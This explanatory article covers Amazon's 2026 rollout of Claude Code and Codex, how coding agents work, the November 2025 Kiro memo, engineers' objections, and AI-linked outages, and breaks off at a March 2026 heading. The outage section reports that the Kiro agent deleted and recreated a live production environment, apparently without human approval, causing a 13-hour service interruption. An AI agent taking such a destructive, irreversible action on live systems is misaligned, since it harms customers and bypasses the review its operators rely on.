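# Amazon's company-wide rollout of Claude Code and Codex in May 2026

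## What are coding agents, and what are Claude Code, Codex and Kiro?

In early May 2026 Amazon opened Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to all of its corporate employees, and said Codex, the competing tool from OpenAI, would follow on May 12. Jim Haughwout, Amazon's vice president of software builder experience, announced both in a note to staff, according to The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees*. Amazon had recommended its own tool, Kiro, since November 2025, and its engineers needed special clearance to use Claude Code for production code, which runs in live products and services. Engineers could seek approval under the rule that TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) described in February, so Orosz (2026) slightly overstates the old policy on Claude Code by calling it a ban in *The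 Pulse*.

Claude Code, Codex and Kiro are coding agents. A coding agent is an AI program that carries out a software task over many steps by reading files, editing code, running commands and checking the results. Inline assistants, by contrast, suggest code while a programmer types and, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, have access only to the current file.

### One bug fix, step by step

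Suppose an online shop has a bug that gives customers a discount twice if they type the same code twice. An engineer starts the agent in the folder that holds the shop's code and types a request to find and fix the cause.

That sentence is only a small part of what reaches the AI model, the trained system that produces text and code. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), OpenAI's program adds standing instructions, a list of available tools, the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it needs permission, and the folder the engineer is working in. The model then returns either a final message for the engineer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details, such as which command to run. The model cannot open a file itself, so the program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole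 conversation back to the model.

In the shop's case, the model first searches for the word "discount". It finds two files, one containing the code for the shopping basket and the other containing its tests, which are small programs that check whether the basket behaves correctly. After reading both, the model proposes an edit that keeps a list of the codes a customer has entered and refuses any code already on it. Depending on the settings, the program either saves the change immediately or shows it to the engineer and waits for approval.

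The program then runs the tests, and one fails. It covers a customer who enters a code, removes it, and then enters it again. That customer should get the discount, but the code is still on the new list, so the basket refuses it. The program adds the error message to the conversation, like any other result, and the model proposes a second edit, which takes a code off the list when the customer removes it from the basket. Now all the tests pass. The model then describes the change without making a tool call, so the program hands control back to the engineer.

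The engineer then reviews the changed lines, and often a colleague does too, before the change goes into the live shop. This review is needed because tests catch only the errors they check for. If nobody had written the test for removing a code, every test would have passed after the flawed first edit, and the agent would have stopped there.

Developers call this cycle the agent loop. It can be short. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports success. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* says the loop sometimes repeats dozens of times for a single request, and Bolin says the agent can make hundreds of tool calls.

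Settings determine how much an agent may do between request and review. In Claude Code's manual mode, the engineer approves each file edit and command. Another mode allows file edits without approval. In automatic mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it, so the engineer can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these copies cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. An agent with access to a live service can therefore make mistakes that can't be undone this way, which is one good reason for a company to have stricter rules for production code than for prototypes.

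### Tokens and inference

Each call to the model is a run of inference, which means using a trained model rather than training one. The model works in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Software turns the prompt into a series of numbers, one for each token, and turns the model's output tokens back into text. Providers generally bill for both input and output tokens.

The total number of tokens the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because the program resends the earlier conversation at each step of the loop. If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each step, the conversation is 20,000 tokens long after 10 steps, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 20,000 = 110,000 tokens. After 100 steps, the conversation is 200,000 tokens long and the model has processed 10.1 million. In general, if each of *n* steps adds *k*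 tokens, the model processes *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total.

Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows in this way, and describes the usual remedy, prompt caching. The service reuses its computation for the part of the prompt it has already processed and processes only what follows, so the amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. This works only if the start of the new prompt exactly matches the old one. If someone switches models or changes the list of tools halfway through a task, the match fails and the service has to process the conversation again.

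Each model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one inference call, counting input and output together. When a conversation nears that limit, Claude Code and Codex both replace it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this can drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and advises engineers to put lasting rules in a separate file.

The choice of model can also change a task's list price in Kiro fortyfold. Kiro charges in credits, and a task that costs 10 credits with automatic model selection costs 20 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.5 with Qwen3 Coder Next, a cheap Chinese model.

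### Model, harness and service

Claude Code, Codex and Kiro are harnesses, meaning the software around a model that gives it files, tools, instructions and permissions. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes a harness as a scaffold that manages the code the model sees, runs tools and handles the feedback from each step. News reports about coding agents often don't distinguish the harness from the model or from the service that runs the model.

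In the discount example, the model produced the two edits. The harness ran the search, saved the files, ran the tests and enforced the permissions. The service, a cloud system, received each prompt, ran the model on its own computers and returned the output. At Amazon, that service is Amazon Bedrock, part of the company's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock offers models from several developers. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced additions from the DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families, all open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

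One layer can change while the others stay the same. An engineer can switch Claude Code from one Claude model to another mid-session. In Codex, the address of the service is a setting, so the same harness can send prompts to any service that accepts the same format. Companies outside Amazon could run Claude Code on Bedrock well before Amazon's own staff had general access to it. HKU SPACE's *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025) gives instructions from November 2025, including ways to log in that tie each use to a named person.

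Kiro combines Anthropic's Claude models with Amazon's own tooling, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* reported in November 2025 that Kiro relied in large part on Anthropic's technology, though not on Claude Code. Tangermann wrote in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that employees were calling for access to "Anthropic's Claude". They already had Claude models through Kiro, but most of them did not have Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, for production work.

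Two engineers, one in Kiro and the other in Claude Code, could send the discount bug to the same Claude model and get different results, because the model would receive different standing instructions and tools and might see different files before proposing an edit. Many engineers wanted Claude Code even though Kiro already gave them Claude, which suggests that the harness matters a good deal in daily work. This evidence is weak on its own, since the two products may also have offered different Claude versions or allowed different amounts of use.

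### The three products

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. It began as a program for the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and now also works through a desktop app, code editors and the messaging service Slack. It can run any command that the engineer could run in the terminal. It normally starts work directly from the request, but engineers who want a plan first can choose a mode in which it explores the project and proposes changes without editing the source files.

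OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025. The name now covers several products. Bolin lists the command-line program, a cloud version and an extension for the editor VS Code, all with the same harness. OpenAI also uses the name for some of its models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, so "Codex" in a news report can mean either the product or the model. Like Claude Code, Codex starts the loop as soon as it receives a request. It runs its commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with limits on file and network access, but the sandbox doesn't cover tools that a user connects from elsewhere, which need their own safeguards.

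Amazon launched Kiro on July 14, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It started as a code editor with a built-in agent. A command-line version followed that November, when the product became "generally available", according to Kiro's announcement. Amazon pitched Kiro as a way to get from a prototype to a finished product. In the launch post, *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh, two of Kiro's managers, wrote that a few prompts can produce a working application but leave the requirements unclear and the model's assumptions unrecorded. Programmers use the term "vibe coding" for describing what they want and accepting the result without much planning.

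Kiro writes a specification before it writes code. For a new feature, Kiro's *Specs* describes three documents: the requirements, with conditions the finished feature must meet; a technical design; and a list of tasks. The engineer can comment on each document before the agent moves on. Kiro then works out which tasks depend on one another and runs the independent ones at the same time.

Kiro handles a bug similarly, but with an analysis of the fault in place of the requirements. Kiro's *Bugfix Specs* prescribes three headings for the analysis: current behaviour, expected behaviour and unchanged behaviour. For the discount bug, the current behaviour would be that a customer who enters a code twice gets two discounts, and the expected behaviour would be that the customer gets one. The unchanged behaviour would include anything the repair must leave intact, such as a customer being able to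 remove a code and enter it again. In the earlier example, a failed test exposed the problem with re-entering a code after the first edit. With a specification, the engineer has a chance to catch it before the agent changes any code, if somebody thinks to write that behaviour down.

Kiro gives the engineer more to read before coding starts, and for a two-line repair the documents could easily be longer than the fix. For features the engineer already understands well, Kiro has a quicker option that generates all three documents without stopping for approval. Claude Code can also plan before it edits, so the products differ mostly in emphasis. Kiro makes the specification a lasting part of the project, and according to SiliconANGLE, an engineer can update it from the code as the code changes.

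Kiro has also become less dependent on Anthropic. An earlier list, Kiro's *Models*, included Claude and open-weight models. By November 2026, engineers could also choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI. AWS now builds tools for its competitors' coding agents as well as its own. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes a toolkit that lets agents operate AWS services and works with Claude Code, Codex and Kiro.

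### Amazon's four roles

Amazon employs the engineers in this story, so it decides which tools they may use at work and pays for them. It also makes Kiro, which competes with Claude Code and Codex for those engineers and for customers elsewhere. Through AWS, it sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, including to companies that want to run Claude Code. Amazon has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI investment is newer. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Amazon had a stake in Anthropic but only a contract to supply cloud computing to OpenAI. Tangermann, writing about the May 2026 change, counted both companies among Amazon's investments.

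These roles give Amazon different interests in the same decision. When an engineer moves from Kiro to Claude Code, the Kiro team loses a user and some of the feedback it relies on to improve the product. AWS runs the inference either way, quite possibly on the same Claude model, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic could become more valuable if Claude Code spreads. As an employer, Amazon has reason to care mainly about whether the engineer gets more done and how many tokens that takes.

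## What did Amazon's November 2025 memo tell engineers to do?

In a November 2025 memo, Amazon recommended its in-house coding tool, Kiro, to its engineers and declined to take on any more coding tools from other companies. Two senior vice presidents signed it, Peter DeSantis of AWS utility computing and Dave Treadwell of eCommerce Foundation, so it had backing from both the cloud and retail businesses. Amazon posted the memo on its internal news site. Reuters saw a copy, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed it. *Amazon Urges Staff to Use In-House Kiro Over Rival AI Coding Tools* (botbeat, 2025) dates the Reuters report to November 24.

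Kiro had only recently left preview. SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro into general availability with team features and CLI support* (2025) reported its full release on November 17, a week before news of the memo.

### The wording

DeSantis and Treadwell wrote, "We're making Kiro our recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon." They promised to "continue to support existing tools in use today" but said they did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools." In the other lines Reuters quoted, they asked engineers for help and feedback.

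Read literally, the memo forbids nothing. Engineers can decline a recommendation, and a plan not to support a tool is not an order not to use it. In practice the difference may be small, because support in a large company usually includes a security review, licences, connections to internal code systems and help when the tool breaks. Few engineers would use a tool for serious work without those.

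The promise about existing tools is harder to interpret because Reuters quoted no list of the tools it covered. If Claude Code was one of them, the promise applied to it, but Reuters wrote that the guidance "would seem to preclude" Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a popular AI code editor from a startup of the same name.

Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees* later reported that internal guidance from late 2025 encouraged Kiro over non-approved tools for production code, and that Claude Code needed special clearance for that use. The Times of India's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool* reported that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, there was no explicit ban, only "stricter requirements" for tools that produce production code, and employees could seek exceptions. The approval rule did not cover experiments and prototypes.

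Put together, the memo and the rules around it left engineers with this:

| Tool | Amazon's position in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kiro | Recommended |
| Claude Code | Formal approval needed for production code |
| Codex | Marked "Do Not Use" |
| Other third-party tools already in use | Support continues |
| Additional third-party tools | No plans to support them |

Only the Codex entry is an outright prohibition, and it predates the memo.

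### Codex, Claude Code and Cursor before the memo

Amazon was wary of outside AI before the memo. Business Today's *Amazon stops employees from using generative AI tools like ChatGPT* (2024) describes an internal policy that warned that AI providers might claim ownership or licensing rights over anything employees typed in, including emails, internal documents and material on unreleased products.

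Before the memo, Amazon held talks about adopting an outside tool, Cursor, after employees asked for it. An HR manager was optimistic, provided that Cursor could meet the company's "high security bar", according to Business Insider's *Amazon is in talks to roll out AI coding assistant Cursor internally*. Amazon already had competing tools of its own, Q and Cedric, and one employee praised the company for considering Cursor anyway. From November, Amazon would refuse new outside tools like Cursor by default, regardless of what a security review might find.

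Amazon marked Codex "Do Not Use" in October 2025 after assessing it for about six months, so the assessment must have begun soon after Codex launched that April. Reuters reported the result but not the reasons, so it is unclear whether Amazon found a security problem, disliked the contract terms or preferred its own product.

Claude Code briefly carried the same label, which Amazon removed after a reporter asked about it. Somebody may have applied the label by mistake, or Amazon may not have wanted to defend it in public. It would be odd for a company to drop a serious security finding for either reason.

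Amazon's earlier internal guidance described Claude Code as having passed security and legal review for use at work, but employees said Amazon later removed that wording, according to dev.ua's *Amazon engineers are outraged*, which retells Business Insider's reporting. This is another sign that security was not the only obstacle, though Amazon may have found a new concern. Amazon did not publicly explain the change to employees.

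### How a recommendation became a "ban"

Reuters opened its report by saying that Amazon "suggested" engineers avoid outside code-generation tools. Several retellings made the memo sound stricter. People Matters ran the headline *Amazon memo reveals push for employees to use only Kiro*, though its article correctly reports that Amazon would keep supporting some external tools. botbeat tagged its article as being about a third-party tool "ban", but the first paragraph describes advice. The Times of India's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding* quotes the refusal to support additional tools but omits the first half of the same sentence, which promises continued support for existing ones.

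Amazon's own executives used stronger language too. On December 2 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said at re:Invent, the company's annual conference, that "all of Amazon decided to standardize on Kiro" the week before. He called it the "official" AI development environment, according to Kazuya's automatically generated transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Constellation Research's *AWS' Kiro launches autonomous agents for individual developers* also reported that Amazon was standardising its developers on Kiro. ThreatCluster's *AWS admits AI coding tools cause problems*, a copy of a report in The Register, took the speech as confirmation that Kiro was now the standard across the company.

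Even Garman's version falls short of a ban, because a company can have an official tool and tolerate others. But engineers without approval could not, for the time being, write production code in Claude Code. The harsher summaries are roughly right on that point, but wrong when they extend the rule to all outside tools and all kinds of work.

### The reasons Amazon gave

DeSantis and Treadwell cited engineers' feedback as a reason, telling them that they played "a critical role shaping these products" and that Amazon used their comments to improve the products. Software companies call it dogfooding when employees use their company's own product daily and report its faults to the colleagues who develop it.

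Garman's speech gave the example of an Amazon team that used Kiro to rebuild a large system. At first the engineers gave the agent small tasks and checked each one. They got more done once they set it broad goals and ran several tasks at once, but then they became the bottleneck, because the agents kept stopping to wait for instructions. The engineers saw in their records that progress halted when everybody went to sleep. Amazon says these lessons led to its "frontier agents", including a version of Kiro that works for hours or days without intervention.

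This is a good argument for having many Amazon engineers use Kiro, but a weaker one for steering nearly all of them to it. The Kiro team already had plenty of outside users to learn from. According to Kiro, more than 100,000 developers tried it within five days of the July launch, and the number had more than doubled by October. Amazon's engineers can still offer things that outsiders can't, such as experience with very old and very large internal systems, and they can show the team the actual code. But engineers who move freely between Kiro and Claude Code can tell the team where Claude Code is better, and a policy that keeps them in Kiro loses some of that information.

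Amazon's other stated reason was speed. Garman said the company had looked at the tools on the market and concluded that committing further to Kiro was the best way to make its developers faster. In February 2026, a spokesperson cited "incredible improvements in efficiency and delivery from Kiro".

Garman cited the same rebuilding project as evidence. The team had expected it to take 30 developers 18 months, but six people finished it in 76 days. That is about 15 developer-months of work instead of the planned 540, a factor of 36. However, the 540 figure was an estimate, and estimates for large software projects are often far off. The comparison also covers only one project, which Amazon chose to present. Most importantly, Garman compared Kiro with no agent at all, whereas engineers were choosing between Kiro and other agents. Running tasks in parallel and setting broad goals might have helped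 just as much with Claude Code. The project is some evidence for using coding agents, but little evidence for choosing Kiro over the others.

### The reasons others inferred

TechRepublic attributed Amazon's position mainly to security and compliance, since the company has to protect its own code and its customers' data. The lines of the memo that Reuters quoted do not include this reason, but it is a plausible inference given the 2024 policy, the condition attached to Cursor and the stricter requirements for production code.

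AWS's advice to its customers weakens the inference for Claude Code. On November 19, five days before the Reuters report, AWS published *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock*. The guide recommends logins tied to named people, full monitoring, and a separate AWS account that keeps Claude Code apart from live systems. AWS's *Guidance for Claude Code with Amazon Bedrock* also offers companies "strict control over AI resource access". If those measures were good enough for AWS's customers, Amazon could presumably have used them itself.

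Bedrock controls where the model runs and who may call it, but the harness runs its commands on the engineer's own machine. Amazon writes Kiro and decides when to change it, whereas Anthropic can alter Claude Code's features on its own schedule, and Amazon has to check those updates. Amazon has a real reason to be slower with an outside harness, because its production code keeps other companies' websites running. That reason supports a security review and perhaps a delay more than a general refusal of additional tools.

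Cost is another possible reason, though Amazon did not mention it. Every extra tool needs a review, a contract, training and support staff. Owning the harness also lets a company send easy tasks to cheaper models. But the saving on inference is unclear, because Kiro itself relied largely on Claude. Garman said that all traffic for the latest Claude models on Bedrock ran on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, so Claude Code on Bedrock would have used the same chips as any other Bedrock customer of those models. Any difference in inference cost would depend mainly on how many tokens each harness used, and Amazon did not publish those figures for comparison.

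Competition was also a factor. Reuters described the memo as a move to strengthen Kiro at a time when Amazon was fighting a reputation for trailing in AI tools. The market was valuable. Cursor, founded in 2022, had a valuation of $29.3 billion and had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue with just over 300 employees, according to Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). It is harder for a company to sell a tool when its own engineers prefer a competitor's. Garman told customers about Amazon's internal switch in the same part of his speech where he offered qualified startups a free year of Kiro for up to 100 people.

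### Did the policy need to be this restrictive?

The memo was easier to defend than the engineers' complaints might suggest. Constellation Research reported that Kiro had added Claude Opus 4.5, then new, in November, so engineers who moved to Kiro could change the harness and keep much the same model. A shared harness lets teams reuse one another's instructions and specifications, and a security team can examine one product more closely than it could examine five. New internal tools tend to start out worse than established competitors, and they may never get the use they need to improve if everyone waits for them to get better. DeSantis and Treadwell left existing tools in place and Amazon kept an exceptions process, which limited the harm if the decision was wrong.

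However, Amazon could have gained most of these benefits without holding back Claude Code. The Kiro team could have learned from tens of thousands of willing users, and AWS had already worked out how companies could run Claude Code under their own access controls. Lowering support costs does require a short list of tools, but Claude Code could have been on it. Of the benefits, the sales claim that all of Amazon had standardised on Kiro depends most on near-universal use. Competition therefore probably shaped the restrictive part of the policy more than Amazon's stated reasons indicate, though no published document shows this.

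Even as a commercial strategy, the memo's guidance worked against some of Amazon's other interests. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, and Business Insider put the value of its stake at more than $60 billion by February 2026. Anthropic had also committed to using at least one million Trainium chips. AWS was selling access to Claude Code through Bedrock, and the engineers who had to sell it were among the first to object.

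## Why did Amazon's engineers object?

The engineers' complaints became public in February 2026, when Business Insider published an account based on internal messages. The employees it quoted wanted Amazon to approve Claude Code for everyday work. Many thought it was better than Kiro, and some had the job of selling Claude Code to AWS customers while Amazon restricted their own use of it.

Internal messages are good evidence of what some employees thought, but weaker evidence of how many agreed. Reporters choose what to quote, and engineers who are content with Kiro have little reason to post.

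### What the special clearance covered

Most of the anger was about the clearance rule rather than the November memo, which only recommended Kiro. Teams needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production code or live products. In the online shop, an engineer would have needed clearance to fix the discount bug in the live basket with Claude Code, but not to use it to try out a new basket design that no customer would see.

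The line between prototypes and production code is unclear because successful prototypes often become products. If the team wanted to release the new basket design it had prototyped with Claude Code, the rule could apply. Amazon's spokesperson said it covered "the tools used to develop production code", according to The Times of India. Read plainly, that would include Claude Code once the prototype went live, so the team would have to get clearance late or rebuild the feature with Kiro. Amazon did not publicly explain how it handled such cases.

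It also did not say who decided on requests, what they looked for, how long they took or how many they refused. It is unclear whether an approval covered a team permanently or only for one project. Orosz was close to the truth in calling the policy a ban if teams waited for months and were usually refused, but the clearance was a formality if Amazon approved nearly every request within two days.

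The complaints suggest that the clearance was more than a formality, since people rarely campaign against a quick form. But some of those who complained may never have applied and may only have guessed at how hard it was. Employees also complained about a lack of transparency, because they did not know why Amazon had withheld general approval from Claude Code when it had apparently passed the company's own reviews.

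TechRepublic reported a related criticism, that the policy was a broad restriction rather than a set of controls matched to particular risks. Amazon answered that the stricter requirements applied "specifically" to production code. That narrows the rule, but production code varies widely in how much harm a fault can do. A fault in a page that shows ten colleagues the lunch menu is a nuisance, while a fault in the checkout can stop customers from buying anything. As reported, the rule did not distinguish between them. A policy with lighter checks for low-risk products would have met much of this criticism and kept the protection where Amazon needed it most.

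### The thread with 1,500 endorsements

About 1,500 employees supported officially adopting Claude Code in one internal forum thread, according to Slashdot's summary of the Business Insider report. With general approval, each team would presumably not have had to apply for its own clearance.

The 1,500 endorsers were a small part of Amazon. In March 2026, The Guardian's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* gave the number of corporate employees as "hundreds of thousands". The endorsers would be 0.75% of 200,000 employees, or 0.5% of 300,000. Many corporate employees write no code, so the number of software engineers would be a better comparison, but the accounts of the thread don't give it. If Amazon had 50,000 software engineers, a figure used only for illustration, the endorsers would be 3% of them, assuming they were all engineers. The reports describe them only as "employees".

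None of these percentages measures support for Claude Code. A forum thread attracts people who already care about the subject, whereas a poll samples people and also records those who disagree. The other 99% of corporate staff may have agreed, disagreed or never seen the thread. The percentages therefore don't show that Amazon's engineers as a whole rejected the policy, or that 99% of corporate staff were happy with it.

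At least 1,500 people opposed company policy on a programming tool in a company forum. Amazon had cut 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce, according to The Times of India. Some others who agreed with the thread may therefore have thought it wiser to keep quiet.

The thread was a forum post that employees could endorse, though some retellings wrongly call it a signed petition. Amazon staff did write a petition in 2023, which began "We, the undersigned" and called on the company to cancel Jassy's order to return to the office. They cited internal survey data to argue that most staff wanted to come in less often. About 5,000 employees signed it, Fortune (2023) reported, while some 16,000 joined a Slack channel about the dispute. Endorsing a forum post is probably closer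 to joining the channel than to signing the petition, since it takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a list of demands. Someone could endorse the adoption of Claude Code and still think Kiro was a good tool.

AECJ, a climate campaign group of Amazon employees, has also published a real open letter about AI. The *AI Open Letter* has more than 1,000 employee signatures and asks Jassy and his senior team for a more responsible rollout of AI, whereas the 1,500 endorsers wanted Amazon to approve an AI tool. Adding the two groups together would combine employees who wanted different things.

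### Was Kiro the weaker tool?

Many employees in the thread argued that Claude Code was the better tool. Others claimed only that it did better on certain tasks, which the published excerpts don't identify.

Kiro already ran on Claude models, so the argument was largely about the harness. In the comments on Slashdot's summary, one reader pointed out that Kiro offered several Claude models inside an ordinary code editor and asked "what the big fuss is about". Another replied that Claude Code's strength was its range of plugins and the freedom to adapt it to one's own way of working. Neither comment is evidence about Amazon, but the second suggests why engineers might have resisted a switch even if the two tools were equally good before any customization. An engineer who has spent months collecting plugins and writing instructions for Claude Code loses much of that work by moving to Kiro. Some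 of what engineers experienced as Kiro's weakness could have been the difficulty of changing tools.

A separate complaint was about Nova, Amazon's own family of models, and hardly reflects on Kiro. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they preferred Claude to Nova for coding. One AWS engineer said, "I didn't even know we had a model."

Amazon's spokesperson said that Kiro had made work at Amazon more efficient and that its customer growth was "rapidly accelerating", but did not compare the two tools directly. Both claims could be true even if Kiro was the worse tool. The customer growth does suggest that people outside Amazon found Kiro useful, though Amazon was also giving some startups a free year of it. Neither Amazon nor its engineers published a side-by-side test. The engineers' view still deserves some weight, because the rules let them try both tools on prototypes, and those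 who had done so were comparing from experience.

### Would slower work put Amazon behind its rivals?

Engineers warned that limiting their choice of tools would slow development. If Claude Code was better, each task would take a little longer without it, and teams that waited for approval to use it would lose more time. Meanwhile, rivals could let their engineers use whichever agent worked best. The Business Insider report contrasted Amazon with Microsoft, which had asked its engineers to try Claude Code alongside its own GitHub Copilot.

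Amazon also cited speed, but it disagreed with the engineers about which agent would help them work faster. Its spokesperson said the company wanted all its employees to use Kiro "to deliver faster for our customers".

The size of the loss depends on the gap between the two agents, and nobody published a figure for that. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks that either agent can do, and Claude Code finishes them in 10% less time. Without Claude Code, that engineer loses one hour a week, or 2.5% of working time, which is hard to notice. Across 10,000 engineers, the loss is 10,000 hours a week, the working time of 250 people, which could still matter to Amazon.

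But only a much larger gap would put a company of Amazon's size behind its rivals within a few months. The warning is more plausible over the longer run, because coding agents were improving quickly and a company that refused additional outside tools by default would be late to adopt each new tool that surpassed its own.

### Selling a tool they could not freely use

Part of AWS sales engineers' job was selling Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, but they needed clearance to use it for their own production work. One predicted that customers would ask "why they should trust or use a tool that we did not approve".

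The rule let staff use Claude Code for experiments, which presumably included the demonstrations that sales engineers build for customers. Some summaries of the complaint therefore overstate the restriction, such as Slashdot's description of staff as "not being permitted to use it themselves". Staff could know the product well, but they could not tell customers that Amazon trusted it for general use on live services, which is what a cautious buyer would most want to hear.

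The timing made it worse, because AWS published a Claude Code guide for customers in the same month as the memo. HKU SPACE's copy of the guide advertised "proven patterns that can be deployed in hours". In the guide, AWS rated plain API keys, password-like codes that a program sends with each request, as a high security risk because they never expire and don't show who used them. It recommended logins tied to named people, which last 12 hours at most. A sales engineer could take a customer through all this in an afternoon and then go back to a team that still needed formal approval. AWS was selling the set-up as ready for business use, although a customer might also spend months on a security review before deciding whether to trust the software.

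Amazon replied that it had "a strong strategic partnership with Anthropic" and pointed to its exceptions process. A sales engineer could therefore truthfully tell a customer that Amazon is especially strict about production code and allows Claude Code for it case by case. But that is a poor sales pitch, because most customers would be buying Claude Code to write production code.

The sellers' complaint was the strongest. The others depended on how good Kiro was, which people could dispute. But even if Kiro had been the better tool, AWS would still have been recommending one policy to its customers while Amazon followed a stricter one.

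### Should an in-house tool win users on merit?

One employee wrote that a tool that falls behind its rivals "offers no real innovation", and that Kiro's "only survival mechanism becomes forced adoption rather than genuine value". Engineers would choose Kiro without being steered if it was good. Steering them toward a bad tool would hide its problems from the people who could fix them.

A Slashdot reader who claimed to have worked at Amazon Games said managers there told developers to use Lumberyard, Amazon's new game engine, instead of the established ones. The reader invited others to name any game that Amazon released in those five years. This is one anonymous recollection, and games fail for many reasons, but it suggests that the worry about compulsory in-house tools was older than Kiro.

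Amazon's spokesperson responded to criticism of Kiro by saying that about 70% of the company's software engineers had used it "at least once in January". That figure counts an engineer who used Kiro once the same as one who used it all month. January 2026 had about 20 working days, so Kiro could have been used on anywhere from 3.5% of all engineers' working days, if each of those engineers used it on a single day, to 70%, if they all used it daily. Amazon's own target for AI-assisted coding required more frequent use, with 80% of developers using AI at least once a week.

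The figure also implies that about 30% of software engineers did not use Kiro in January, two months after the memo. Some of them may have been on leave or writing little code that month. In May, Amazon gave a higher usage figure, 83%.

Even daily use of Kiro would not have resolved the complaint about merit. Engineers who needed an agent for production code could use Kiro immediately but had to apply for Claude Code, so the 70% includes both people who liked Kiro and people who found applying too much trouble. An engineer could use Kiro every day and still endorse Claude Code in the forum thread. By making Kiro easier to get, Amazon lost its best chance to show that engineers would have chosen it anyway.

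Amazon's engineering leaders later put less emphasis on the choice of tool. In October 2026, when staff already had general access to Claude Code, the leaders revised the company's guideline for the role of software engineer. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says that the outcome matters most, not the tools an engineer uses. The employees who wanted Claude Code in February could have made a similar argument.

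## Did AI coding tools cause outages at Amazon?

AI tools played some part in at least two outages at Amazon between December 2025 and March 2026. Amazon accepts this but denies that the tools caused either outage. In February and March, the Financial Times reported that the tools played a larger role, and Amazon responded to each report with a public correction. Amazon is right on several details, but its explanation for both outages, "user error", leaves out part of what went wrong.

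### The Cost Explorer interruption in December 2025

In mid-December, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to see what they are spending, stopped working in one region (a geographic group of data centres). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, make, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose as its fix to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections that the service runs on.

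Quinn (2026) writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Kiro did the rebuild through CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds infrastructure from a written description. A rebuild is an ordinary repair for a test environment, but on a live system, customers lose the service until it is finished.

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". The engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more than it should have. A spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reported that AWS also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said a person working by hand could have caused the same problem.

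Both sides therefore accept that Cost Explorer failed, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. In its public statement, Amazon called the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

Amazon has a good case that the event was small. It affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Quinn objects that Cost Explorer was down for all of AWS's separate mainland China operation, but AWS says only one of the two regions there was affected. Either way, Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) greatly overstated the outage by saying that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours".

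By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, so either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had set Kiro to act without asking. Amazon did not publicly say which. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

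### The disputed second event

The same employee spoke of "at least two production outages", and several colleagues confirmed a second one, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. Nobody has published the incident's date, its length or the system involved, so it is weak evidence about what AI tools do.

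After the December interruption, AWS required peer review for production access and gave staff extra training. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by an agent. The Decoder thought the new safeguards did not fit well with the claim of user error. That objection is weak, because a company that had found only a permissions fault would also tighten access.

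### The retail outages of March 2026

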